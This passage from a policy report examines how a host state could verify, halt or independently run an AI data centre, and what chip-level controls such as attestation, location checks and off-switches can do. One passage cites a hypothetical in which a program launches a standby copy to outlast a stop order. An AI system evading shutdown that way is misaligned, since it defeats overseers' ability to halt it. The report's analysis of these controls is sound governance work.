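A state that can see more of the work might also learn more about people and companies that have done nothing wrong. The machines at the invented site process a hospital's patient records and may also hold very valuable models. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some agreements on AI.

Power readings reveal comparatively little, and the IAEA has a useful model for handling them. Its inspectors read their devices on site while the plant's owner supervises, so no data has to leave over a network. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same in data centres. The owner could also open a random sample of the devices to check that they do nothing else.

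A hash of a very short message can reveal the message, because someone could hash all likely messages and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could identify any meaningful text of fewer than seven tokens (words or parts of words) within a month. They therefore recommend packaging at least ten tokens together or calculating each hash over many packets.

The auditing room is the most sensitive part, because the verifier's own computer handles the original data there. Cankaya writes that there is practically no tolerance for leaks of these data. Even a deliberate fault could reveal one bit of information, so the two sides would have to limit how many faults they accept. Harack and colleagues would put such checks in a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. Cankaya prefers a room on the site, so that confidential data never leave the building.

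These safeguards protect the operator's secrets from a rival government better than they protect the public from the host state, which controls the police and can change the rules. The operator would have to keep a complete record of its customers' traffic, perhaps for years, including much that it might otherwise have deleted. Cankaya sees an advantage in the verifier being able to search old records with new software for new kinds of violation, but a future government might use the same ability to look for political opponents.

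Baker and colleagues warn that verification could centralise information and power. They propose limiting it to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement that the monitoring equipment can carry out. At the invented site, a domestic court or data-protection authority could run one of the three computers in the auditing room and veto any new search. This would slow the government down, but the hospital's patients would be protected by a body that does not answer to the ministry that wants the data.

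## Can a state stop the hardware, or keep it running alone?

A state that holds the hardware can halt it much more easily than it can keep it running after the foreign companies have left. An accelerator needs electricity, cooling, a network, valid logins and working software at the same time. Officials can stop useful work by taking away any one of these, but they have to supply all five to keep the accelerator running. If the state had an independent 90 percent chance of securing each one, its chance of securing all five would be only 59 percent.

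### Cutting the power

At the invented 50-megawatt site, the utility could open its breaker within minutes of an order. But engineers design most data centres to survive a power cut. On 22 July 2026, a power line failed in Northern Virginia, and data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts in total left the grid without warning and switched to backup generation. It was the largest such event that PJM, the regional grid operator, had experienced. After a smaller event in July 2024, the *Incident Review* by NERC, the grid reliability body, found that data centres had switched themselves to backup power. They stayed off the grid for hours, according to Data Center Dynamics.

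Some newer AI sites lack backup power for their GPUs. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the company chose a site in Atlanta where grid power was reliable enough to do without on-site generators and backup batteries for the GPUs. Cutting grid power would stop those GPUs. Officials need to know whether a site has backup power before they rely on a grid cut to stop it.

If the invented site has diesel generators, they would burn about 12,500 litres an hour at full load, or 300,000 litres a day, which is about ten road tankers of fuel. Police could turn the tankers back and wait for the site's fuel to run out. Sending in electricians with a police escort to shut down the generators would be faster, though it might take a few hours if the staff refused to open the doors.

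A state can prepare for this before it connects a data centre to the grid. Utility Dive reports that a 2025 Texas law requires data centres and other large, non-critical customers to accept power cuts in a grid emergency. According to Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*, utilities must, with some exceptions, have the equipment to cut off a new large customer before they connect it. A host state could extend the same rule to generators. The law also includes a voluntary scheme that gives customers at least 24 hours' notice. That is reasonable in a power shortage, but a host state should be more careful about copying it, because a hostile operator could use the time to move its work abroad.

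Cutting off many sites at once could also disturb the grid. In Virginia the sudden loss of demand caused large swings in voltage and frequency, and PJM needed nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within its limits.

### Network cuts, seals and seizure

The table gives rough estimates for the invented site, excluding any time in court.

| Method | Time to take effect | What could keep the work going |
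|---|---|---|
| Open the utility's breaker | Minutes | Batteries, then generators |
| Shut down the generators | Hours, or days if officials wait for the fuel to run out | Fuel deliveries, staff who refuse entry |
| Cut the fibre | Minutes to hours | Satellite links, or work that needs nothing from outside |
| Seal the switches and server halls | Hours | Anyone willing to break the seals |
| Remove the servers | Weeks | Copies of the work in another country |

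If telecoms companies cut the fibre but the power stays on, customers lose their AI services at once. A training run may continue, because its data are already in the building, but the cut would make it hard for the operator to get the finished model out.

A seal is a numbered tag that shows whether somebody has opened a switch or a door. It doesn't physically prevent a restart, so inspectors have to either come back and check it or watch the electricity meters. Seals are still useful for a stop that has to last 30 days, because the police don't have to occupy the building the whole time.

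Seizing the hardware is slow because there is so much of it. A server with eight accelerators weighs roughly 130 kilograms, so all 3,750 weigh almost 490 tonnes. If ten teams each needed half an hour per server, they would finish in about 23 eight-hour days. Officials could remove the internal network's switches much faster. Each server could still work alone, but nobody could train a large model across thousands of accelerators.

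Most of these methods would disrupt the hospital as much as they would a banned customer, because only the control plane shows which servers each customer is using.

### Why the work may resume abroad

Training software regularly saves its progress so that a fault does not destroy weeks of work. Suppose the saved state of a large model takes up 14 terabytes. Over one 100-gigabit link, the operator could send it to another country in about 19 minutes and continue training there, if it had enough free accelerators. Officials who want to prevent this should cut the fibre before the power. Even then, the operator may already have yesterday's copy abroad and so lose only a day's work.

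Large cloud companies are trying to make such moves easy. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, says the company is aiming for infrastructure that can "serve any workload, anywhere", according to W.Media's *Microsoft launches “planet-scale AI superfactory” in Atlanta*.

Sahoo and Shenk examine a similar problem within a single system. In their hypothetical architecture, a stop order covers only the copies of a program that exist when officials issue it, so the system can create a standby copy afterwards and run that instead. They conclude that a lasting stop must also apply to a program's successors. A host state can include this requirement in its order, but it cannot enforce the order in another country without that country's help. It can therefore truthfully claim only that no job is running on its 30,000 accelerators, not that the customer's work has ended.

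### What a state needs to run the site alone

If the operator and the vendor both withdraw and the state wants to keep the machines working, it first needs passwords and keys. With physical access, technicians can often reset a server's management password, erase its disks and install freely available software for assigning jobs. But if the operator has encrypted the disks and keeps the keys abroad, the state would have working machines without the models and customer data stored on them. The hospital could resume its service only if it had its own copy of the model and a backup of the patient records.

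The state also needs people who can run a large cluster, because engineers abroad may have done most of the work on networking, storage and job scheduling. Breakdowns are frequent. Meta had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 accelerators, according to notes by the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood. At the same rate, a job using the whole invented site would be interrupted about 14 times a day.

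Firmware is less urgent because the installed version keeps working, but the state should store copies of the vendor's signed files in case it has to reinstall firmware on a device or a spare part arrives with a different version. It also needs long-term licences, or replacements for programs whose licences would expire. Even with all of these, it would still need spare parts.

### How many accelerators would survive without spares?

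In Meta's 54 days, 220 of the interruptions came from faults in the accelerators or their memory. Tom's Hardware converts this into an annual failure rate of about 9 percent. If a fraction r of the working accelerators fails each year and nobody replaces them, the number still working after t years is

30,000 × (1 − r)ᵗ

At a loss rate of 9 percent a year, 27,300 accelerators would be left after one year and about 22,600 after three. Permanent losses may be lower, because the rate counts interruptions and some of the accelerators involved probably worked again after a restart. The software engineer Sean Goedecke has collected signs that GPUs last longer, including an anonymous online comment saying that a university cluster lost less than 20 percent of its GPUs in six years, or under 3.7 percent a year.

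Titan, a US supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 GPUs, is at the other extreme. Its GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, according to a study cited in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. If the failure rate were constant, that would mean about 30 percent failing each year. Titan's GPUs were much older designs, and replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer.

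| Basis for the failure rate | Lost per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University cluster (anecdote) | 3.7% | 28,900 | 27,800 | 26,800 |
| Meta's training run | 9% | 27,300 | 24,800 | 22,600 |
| Titan | 30% | 21,000 | 14,700 | 10,300 |

These figures assume that every working accelerator remains usable. But each server holds eight accelerators, and some jobs need all eight. At a failure rate of 9 percent a year, the probability that all eight are still working after three years is 0.91²⁴, or about 10 percent, so only about 390 of the 3,750 servers would be intact. If technicians could move working accelerators between servers, they could assemble about 2,800 complete servers. The skill to do this may therefore matter more than the exact failure rate.

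The hospital's service needs only 100 servers, so at a 9 percent failure rate it would survive for three years even without such repairs. At Titan's rate, only about 12 servers would be intact after two years, and the service would depend on swapping parts.

Other components fail as well. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from such faults, cites an IBM report of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many of the faults requiring repair by the vendor. If those were percentages of servers and nobody could repair any, between 54 and 78 percent of the servers would still work after a year. Operators normally absorb failures with spare capacity. Cui, Ranjan and Jha (2025) estimate in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* that large systems need 5 to 20 percent more capacity than they use. A state without spare parts could absorb failures by running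 less work than the site was built for.

### An analogy: Western aircraft in Russia

No state has yet had to run a large AI data centre against the will of its operator and vendor, but Russia has done something similar with aircraft. When it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines were flying hundreds of leased Western jets. Russia kept many of them after the owners cancelled the leases, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. Airbus suspended support services and deliveries of spare parts (Varon, Matthews and colleagues, 2025, *Boeing and Airbus shipments passed on to Russia via India, despite sanctions*), as did Boeing.

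Russian airlines kept the jets flying partly by stripping some aircraft to repair others and partly by buying parts through intermediaries. A Reuters analysis carried by Cyprus Mail (2023) found that at least $1.2 billion of parts reached Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023. One Airbus A320 stayed on the ground until a US-made navigation part arrived, then took off a week later. The Moscow Times (2025) reported a lower estimate from the Finnish broadcaster Yle, about €1 billion of Airbus and Boeing parts from February 2022 to September 2024, though Yle noted that the true figure might be higher.

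By June 2026, 130 of the 673 aircraft at Russia's 11 largest airlines were out of service, according to a count by the newspaper Kommersant cited in HNonline.sk's *V Rusku je každé piate lietadlo uzemnené* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026) reports that the state-controlled Aeroflot Group had kept most of its fleet flying, while nearly 30 percent of the other airlines' aircraft were idle. Airlines with many newer Western jets had the most trouble. In October, Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026) reported that the share of grounded aircraft was double the normal rate and that Moscow had asked Vietnam for aircraft, crews and maintenance.

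About four-fifths of the fleet was still in service after four years, but keeping it running took a steady supply of smuggled parts, so this does not show what would happen without them. Russia also had pilots and mechanics who already knew the aircraft, and jets can start without a login from the manufacturer. A host state might find accelerators easier to smuggle than jet engines, but harder to repair.

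### An analogy: the Dutch intervention at Nexperia

The Dutch state had authority over Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, but it had no control over a factory in China that Nexperia needed.

On 30 September 2025, the Dutch minister of economic affairs invoked the Goods Availability Act over what the government called serious governance shortcomings at the chipmaker Nexperia. This allowed the minister to block or reverse the company's decisions, partly to keep its chips available in an emergency, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). The order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business and staff for a year, and no minister had previously used the act since it came into force in 1952, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

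But Malay Mail (2025) reports that about 70 percent of the chips Nexperia made in Europe went to China for packaging. China restricted exports of the finished chips, and Nexperia's Chinese units began to ignore headquarters. Headquarters stopped sending the Chinese plant wafers, the silicon discs that carry the unpackaged chips, because the plant had refused to pay for them. Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) said on 5 November that headquarters could not tell whether or when the plant would deliver anything. The government suspended its order two weeks later. Its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) described the suspension as a constructive step after China had taken measures to restore the supply.

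The order may have helped keep technology and production in Europe, which was another of its aims. It did not secure the finished chips, because the minister's instructions had no effect in the Chinese plant.

The Chinese side, which had the plant, found it easier to stop production than to sustain it. Exports stopped within days, but the plant could not run normally without European wafers. The head of Nexperia China told Yicai Global that the company began looking for other wafers in late 2025 and reached early production with them only in July and August 2026. By then Nexperia had split into two systems, and neither could use the other's factories.

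Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants, as Li (2026) reports in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*. Wingtech maintains that the latest Dutch court ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). A host state that took over the operator's local subsidiary could have the same experience as the Dutch minister, because it would acquire the subsidiary's contracts and buildings but not the passwords held at headquarters.

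### A disconnection test in five stages

A state can find out what it lacks before a crisis by deliberately cutting outside links and support. Doing this to the whole site would be reckless, so officials at the invented site could isolate 100 servers, with 800 accelerators, and run a copy of the hospital's service on them while the real service stays on other machines. The test would run in stages, each keeping the restrictions of the earlier ones.

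1. **Cut the management links.** Officials block all traffic to the operator's headquarters and the vendor, but let test requests through to the service. Local staff then try to start, stop and reassign jobs. Some faults will appear at once, such as logins that need a server abroad. Others may take weeks, because machines often store a temporary permission and ask for a new one only when it expires. A second team, with the operator's passwords, should try to get back in and lock the local staff out.
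2. **Block updates.** The firmware and drivers stay as they are for several months. This stage shows whether the hospital can still install the software it needs, and how many known security flaws build up. A test of a few days would show almost nothing.
3. **Let licences lapse.** Officials can wait for the expiry dates or set the clocks of the isolated servers forward. They learn which programs stop, which lose only some functions, and which keep working. Changing the clocks can also invalidate security certificates, so technicians have to work out which of the two caused a failure.
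4. **Change the staff.** A domestic team that has never worked for the operator takes over, with only the manuals and passwords that the state holds. The organisers then cause a few faults, for example by unplugging a network switch. If the team has to phone a former employee, the manuals are incomplete.
5. **Restart from cold.** The team switches off everything in the isolated section, including storage and login servers, and tries to bring it back. Machines that have run for months may hold keys in memory that disappear when the power goes off. Two systems may also each need the other to start first. This stage comes last because the machines may not come back at all.

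The result should include how long the service ran at each stage and what broke. "The service failed on day 19, when a login certificate expired" is more useful than a general verdict, because the state can fix the certificate and repeat the test. Success with 100 servers would not prove that the state could run all 3,750, which share a much larger network and cooling system.

### What Ruter learned from two buses

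In 2025, Ruter, Oslo's public transport operator, ran a related test to find out what the makers of its electric buses could reach remotely. The test, called "Lion Cage", took place inside a mountain in Sandvika, near Oslo, according to Bus-News. ScandAsia reports that the site blocks all radio communications, so engineers could examine the buses without outside interference.

Ruter compared a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong with a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong had direct digital access to each of its buses for software updates and diagnostics. A mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card gave Yutong access to the system that controls the battery and power supply, so in theory it could stop a bus or make it unusable. Ruter does not report that Yutong had done so.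 The cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures out. The VDL bus could not receive updates remotely.

The engineers also found weaknesses in an update platform that Yutong and other companies use, and its provider has fixed them. The remedy for the bus itself was fairly simple because its critical systems had only one outside connection. Ruter is adding firewalls that keep control local and a delay that lets it examine updates before they reach the bus. It is also tightening its purchasing requirements and working with the authorities on national rules. Ruter wants to act before the next generation of buses arrives because it expects their systems to be more integrated and harder to isolate.

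A data centre already resembles that next generation, because it has many outside connections and depends on some of them for its normal work. Its operator could still hold back updates for inspection, though analysing them could take weeks. Oslo's more useful lesson is that a buyer can discover a remote channel without the manufacturer's help, by isolating one machine and studying its attempted connections.

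### Functions that no test has triggered

Even if the isolated servers pass all five stages, they may contain a function that nobody has activated. An accelerator could, for instance, be designed to shut down when it receives a particular coded message, when its internal counter reaches a certain number of hours, or when it is in a certain country. A disconnection test reveals such a function only if the test happens to trigger it. Cutting the links may even hide a function that depends on a coded message, because the message can no longer arrive.

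Officials can test some conditions deliberately. They could set the clocks three years ahead, which could reveal a shutdown date in that period unless the chip has its own clock. They could also reconnect the servers after the test and record the incoming data. But they cannot try every possible message. A secret 128-bit command has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so trying them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

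Repeating the test would add little, because it would create the same conditions, and the next firmware update could add a new function. To rule out a dormant function, the state would have to examine the chip's design and code, which it may not have permission to see.

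## What can control mechanisms built into chips do?

A disconnection test may miss a function hidden in an accelerator. Some researchers and US legislators want to build control functions into chips openly, so that a chip could report its location, prove what software it runs, or stop working unless it has permission. These functions depend on cryptographic keys, and whoever holds the key that controls a function can use it on machines in another country.

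### Proving what a chip is running

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its own identity and the software it runs. It relies on the root of trust, the part of the chip, with its secret key, on which all its other security checks rest. Nvidia's H100 accelerator already has both, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. In outline, attestation works as follows:

1. At the factory, the vendor gives each chip its own secret key and signs a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only the secret key can produce one.
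2. When the chip starts, it checks the vendor's signature on its firmware and calculates hashes of what it loads.
3. An inspector sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs the number together with the hashes. An old answer would contain the wrong number, so nobody can reuse one.
5. The inspector checks the signature against the vendor's certificate and compares the hashes with a list of approved versions.

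Attestation depends on a key held by the vendor, because the vendor's certificate is the only reason to trust the signature. Officials at the hypothetical 50-megawatt site could use attestation to find out whether any of the 30,000 accelerators had unapproved firmware, but they could not learn from a firmware report which customer was training a model.

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip meant to keep data and code safe even from the machine's owner. Companies sell this protection as "confidential computing". At the invented site, the hospital would request an attestation and, if satisfied with the result, send the key to its patient records through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected area. The operator's engineers could still shut the job down, but they would see only encrypted data. Although the hospital controls the key to its records, it depends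 on the vendor's key to know that the protected area is genuine.

An AI developer could use the same technique to prove to a regulator that it had run a particular safety test, or had stayed below a limit on computing, without revealing its model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says this is not ready for large training runs, partly because an older source found that confidential computing covered only one accelerator at a time. Nvidia had planned to remove that restriction in a later generation, so it may not apply to newer chips.

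### How a location check works

Satellite positioning works badly in a data centre because the signals are too weak to get through the walls, and they are also easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes an alternative that measures how quickly a chip replies to a "landmark server" at a known location. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it, and the server measures the time until the answer arrives. No signal can travel faster than light, so

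maximum distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most five milliseconds in each direction. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum, so the responder is within 1,500 kilometres. Light is slower in optical fibre, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 kilometres. Officials should use the 1,500-kilometre limit if a smuggler might have a radio link, because radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum.

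Cables take detours and network equipment adds delays, so the responder is usually well inside the distance limit. A smuggler can also delay an answer to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. The check can therefore rule out distant countries but cannot show which building the chip is in.

Suppose a landmark server stands 200 kilometres from the invented site, and the nearest country under a US chip ban is 2,000 kilometres from the server. A reply from that country would take at least 13.3 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be there. If the banned country were only 900 kilometres away, the reply would have to arrive in under six milliseconds to rule it out. Using several servers narrows the area where the chip could be, because it must be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a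 network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

The calculation locates whatever device holds the secret key, so it locates the accelerator only if the key cannot leave it. If a smuggler could copy the key, an ordinary computer in the approved country could answer the server's questions while the accelerator went abroad. Without the key, that computer would have to forward the questions to the smuggled accelerator, which would take too long.

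A missing answer is hard to interpret because the accelerator could have been smuggled, broken or switched off. If the host state cut the site's fibre to stop a customer, all 30,000 accelerators would stop answering at once. Officials abroad could not tell from the check alone whether anybody had moved them.

The vendor determines through its certificate which replies count as genuine, and whoever runs the landmark servers receives the results. A host state could run its own server and record each accelerator's public key at customs, so it would not need the vendor's help for every check. But even a one-millisecond reply shows only that the accelerator is within 150 kilometres of the server, so the state would still need inspectors to find an undeclared data hall.

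### Counting operations inside the chip

A counter inside the chip could record the number of operations directly, which an electricity meter cannot do. The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the H100 already counts its operations and the data it moves, but rates these counters as the weakest basis for metering. Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and firmware can access them, so control over them depends on who holds the key for signing firmware.

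A regulator would also have to combine the readings correctly. The European Union's AI Act applies extra obligations to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. If each of the site's 30,000 accelerators performed 400 trillion operations a second, together they would reach that total in about 9.6 days. Each counter would record only about 3.3 × 10²⁰ operations, without identifying the model they were used for. The regulator would therefore need a trustworthy record of which accelerators had worked together.

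### Licences and off-switches

A chip with a counter can also limit its own use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes offline licensing, in which an accelerator drops to 1 percent of its performance when its licence expires. If every licence expired, the entire invented site would do only as much work as 300 accelerators normally do, and the hospital alone needs 800. The licence would be part of the chip, so the state could not avoid it by installing other software, as it could with an expiring licence for a program.

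Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a stronger version that would spread thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip. Each block would perform a simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or passing data along, and would stop doing it without recent permission:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it out of the chip, probably through the chip's owner.
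2. The authoriser, whoever has the right to permit use, signs a licence for that number with a secret key.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. If the licence is valid, it adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

Each licence fits only one random number, so an owner cannot use it twice. The chip stores no secret that would let anybody create a licence, so an attacker cannot create one by reading the chip's contents. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100.

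Petrie chose a switch that stops the chip unless permission arrives, since an "off" signal might never reach a stolen chip in a shielded building. The large number of blocks makes physical attacks harder because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits next to them. Freeing the 30,000 accelerators at the hypothetical site would mean changing more than 150 million blocks.

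Some of the blocks could work without cryptography, in case somebody finds a way to break it. Such a block would share 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each monthly licence would have to contain 50 of them, chosen at random. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50, which gives 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possibilities. With a one-second delay between attempts, trying them all would take about a year.

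Petrie is mainly concerned with a well-funded secret group, but the paper also considers a harder case, in which a state has the chips and openly tries to unlock them. A host state that wanted to keep the hospital running after the authoriser refused a licence would be in that position. Petrie treats such a state as the attacker, even if its own law entitles it to the machines.

With the switch, the host state could stop the site by cutting the power at the utility's breaker but could not restart it without new licences, because every allowance starts at zero when a chip is switched on. The site would also need new licences after an ordinary blackout. Petrie suggests issuing licences that last for days, and carrying requests and licences on storage devices if the network fails. The requests would fit on a memory stick, since 300 million random numbers of 16 bytes each take up 4.8 gigabytes.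 These measures would not help if the authoriser refused to issue licences, and if somebody destroyed every copy of the authoriser's key, the chips would never work again.

These blocks would have to be built into a new generation of chips, but a simpler version might not need new chips. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, a report on technical options for controlling accelerators, think that new firmware could make existing accelerators require occasional permission from the manufacturer or a regulator. At the invented site, the vendor could deliver this firmware as an ordinary signed update. The state could defeat it physically more easily than it could thousands of separate blocks, but to keep it out, the state would have to recognise what the update does before installing it.

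### FlexHEG and rules that can change

A simple off-switch can allow or forbid all work, but it cannot distinguish a hospital's service from a banned training run. Petrie and Aarne propose a more selective system called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Its two main parts are a guarantee processor, which monitors the accelerator's work and checks it against a set of rules, and a secure enclosure, which protects the processor and the accelerator from tampering.

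In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator pass through the guarantee processor, which might replace the network card. The processor could then check what the accelerator does without relying on the accelerator's reports. For instance, it could count the operations in a training run and stop the run when the count reaches a limit.

If the enclosure is used to check past work, it only has to show signs of tampering, so that a cheater risks discovery. To enforce a promise about future work, it must permanently disable the accelerator before an intruder can bypass the rules, because otherwise a government could openly break the enclosure and keep using the accelerator.

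The designers name in advance a group of "stakeholders" who hold the keys for approving new rules. The processor accepts new rules only if enough stakeholders approve, and an update can also change who must approve later ones. Petrie and Aarne want the design to be open so that outsiders can check it for hidden functions, which would address one weakness of a proprietary mechanism.

An added cost of 1 to 2 percent for control mechanisms might be acceptable in typical cases, or 5 percent if regulations required it. Time may be a bigger problem. By one estimate, adding the mechanisms to leading chip designs would take one to four years, and the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in the most advanced AI development. Retrofitting parts to existing servers would be faster, but an attacker could remove them more easily.

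### Which mechanisms are ready?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) grades 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. A "near-term" mechanism still needs engineering work but no fundamental research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype. Ten of the mechanisms rely on the chip or its firmware.

| Mechanism in the chip or its firmware | Grade |
|---|---|
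| Location check | Near-term in software; a tamper-resistant hardware version requires R&D |
| Attestation combined with renewable licences | Near-term on existing security features; requires R&D to resist a hostile state |
| Proof of a workload from a trusted execution environment | Requires R&D |
| Counter for operations | Requires R&D |
| Cryptographic record of a training run | Requires R&D |
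| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Off-switch | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowdown or shutdown | Requires R&D, and politically speculative |
| Limits on links between chips | Speculative |
| Approval of each training run by several parties | Speculative |

The other ten depend mainly on people, records or equipment outside the chip, such as inspections, cloud companies' billing records and export controls. At least a basic version of each is ready or nearly ready.

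The survey finds that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are the least mature, naming operation counters, cryptographic records of training and off-switches. A domestic regulator can often use a cloud company's own records, but rival governments would want evidence that the other side could not falsify even with full access to the hardware.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become widespread. If development had started when the survey appeared, metering would be widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. By then, a few companies may no longer dominate advanced chip production, which would make it harder to get a mechanism into every chip. The survey bases its grades on published work and uses the more cautious grade when sources disagree, so it could miss secret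 progress inside a chip company.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring location checks on exported AI chips. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling China new bill*, Representative Bill Foster originally planned both to track chips and to prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. Foster and seven other legislators introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, and Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) describes only a requirement to verify location.

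Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) cites a 12 November 2026 report by MIT Technology Review that the bill would allow facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from chips. Such an attestation is the company's own assurance about where the chips are, so it needs no cryptography. The strictest option would require an accelerator to signal its location when it comes online.

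A version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 left the choice to the Commerce Department. The text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gave the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, which covered chips that change hands inside a foreign country as well as exports. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the text called for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, so an owner could hide evidence before the auditors arrived.

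The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." He is the only source for this remark, because the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

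Nvidia's products make Foster's account more believable. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers can use to monitor their accelerators and that could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* relays a Reuters report that the software can estimate location from the timing of messages to Nvidia's servers. The estimate is about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation. This shows that tracking can work with a cooperative customer, but not that it would catch a smuggler who tampers with the hardware or software.

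Nvidia has since made the tool compulsory for some customers, before any law required it. Under an announcement reported on 1 December 2026, "neoclouds" (cloud companies specialising in AI) outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to face questions from Congress on export controls. If a neocloud ran the invented site, its accelerators would send this information to a foreign vendor for a foreign regulator, and the host state would have had no say in the requirement.

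In July 2026, legislators moved to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to Congress's annual defence bill. China objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senator Tim Scott, the last legislator whose approval was needed, agreed to the plan on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

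On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The Chip Security Act is one of the bill's measures, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). The House had not yet voted on the text but could do so that week.

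The act would strengthen the US government's ability to locate chips, possibly by sending auditors to data centres abroad, but would not give it a way to switch the chips off. A host state could refuse to admit the auditors, since it has authority over its own territory, but its data centres might then find it harder to buy chips.

### Who gains control?

The same mechanism can increase the key-holder's control and reduce the host state's. The table assumes that the deciding key for the hypothetical site is held abroad.

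| Mechanism | Likely holder of the deciding key | What the holder could do | What the host state could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Vendor | Withdraw a chip's certificate | Customers who insist on a valid one |
| Trusted execution environment | Customer for the data, vendor for the root of trust | Hide work from everyone at the site | Observe |
| Location check | Vendor | Notice that chips may have moved | Little, unless a failed check brings a penalty |
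| Operation counter | Vendor, by signing firmware | Set a limit on use | Direct |
| Licence or off-switch | Vendor or a foreign regulator | Halt the site by not renewing | Sustain |
| FlexHEG | Named group of stakeholders | Change the rules for permitted work | Direct and sustain, if the others outvote it |

If a foreign party held the key to the chips' off-switch, a single refusal would be enough to make the hospital's service fail, even if the state had trained engineers, stored spare parts and built its own control plane. The earlier specification requires the service to survive for 60 days, and licences that last for days would run out long before then.

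If the host state held the key instead, it could stop stolen accelerators at a hidden site, where officials couldn't cut the power because they couldn't find it. It might also be able to stop one banned customer's 800 accelerators while the hospital's kept working. But the operator's control plane assigns jobs to accelerators, so a hostile operator could move the banned customer's job to machines with valid licences. The state would then have to stop more and more of the site.

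A host state might still accept a foreign key in return for access to chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, argue that the US government might extend export controls to countries through which smugglers could send chips to China. Reliable location checks, together with a way to deactivate smuggled chips, could let companies keep selling to those countries. A government with no other source of advanced accelerators could find these terms worth accepting. It would get more hardware but have less control over each accelerator, and the supplier could still change its export rules later.

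Vendors may have commercial reasons to want such mechanisms too. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers have trained AI on Nvidia's gaming chips in violation of its terms of service. A vendor that could see how customers used its chips could enforce those terms and charge different prices for different uses. A host state that agreed to a mechanism for catching smugglers would therefore need to know what else the vendor could do with it.

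### Can confidential computing protect the host state?

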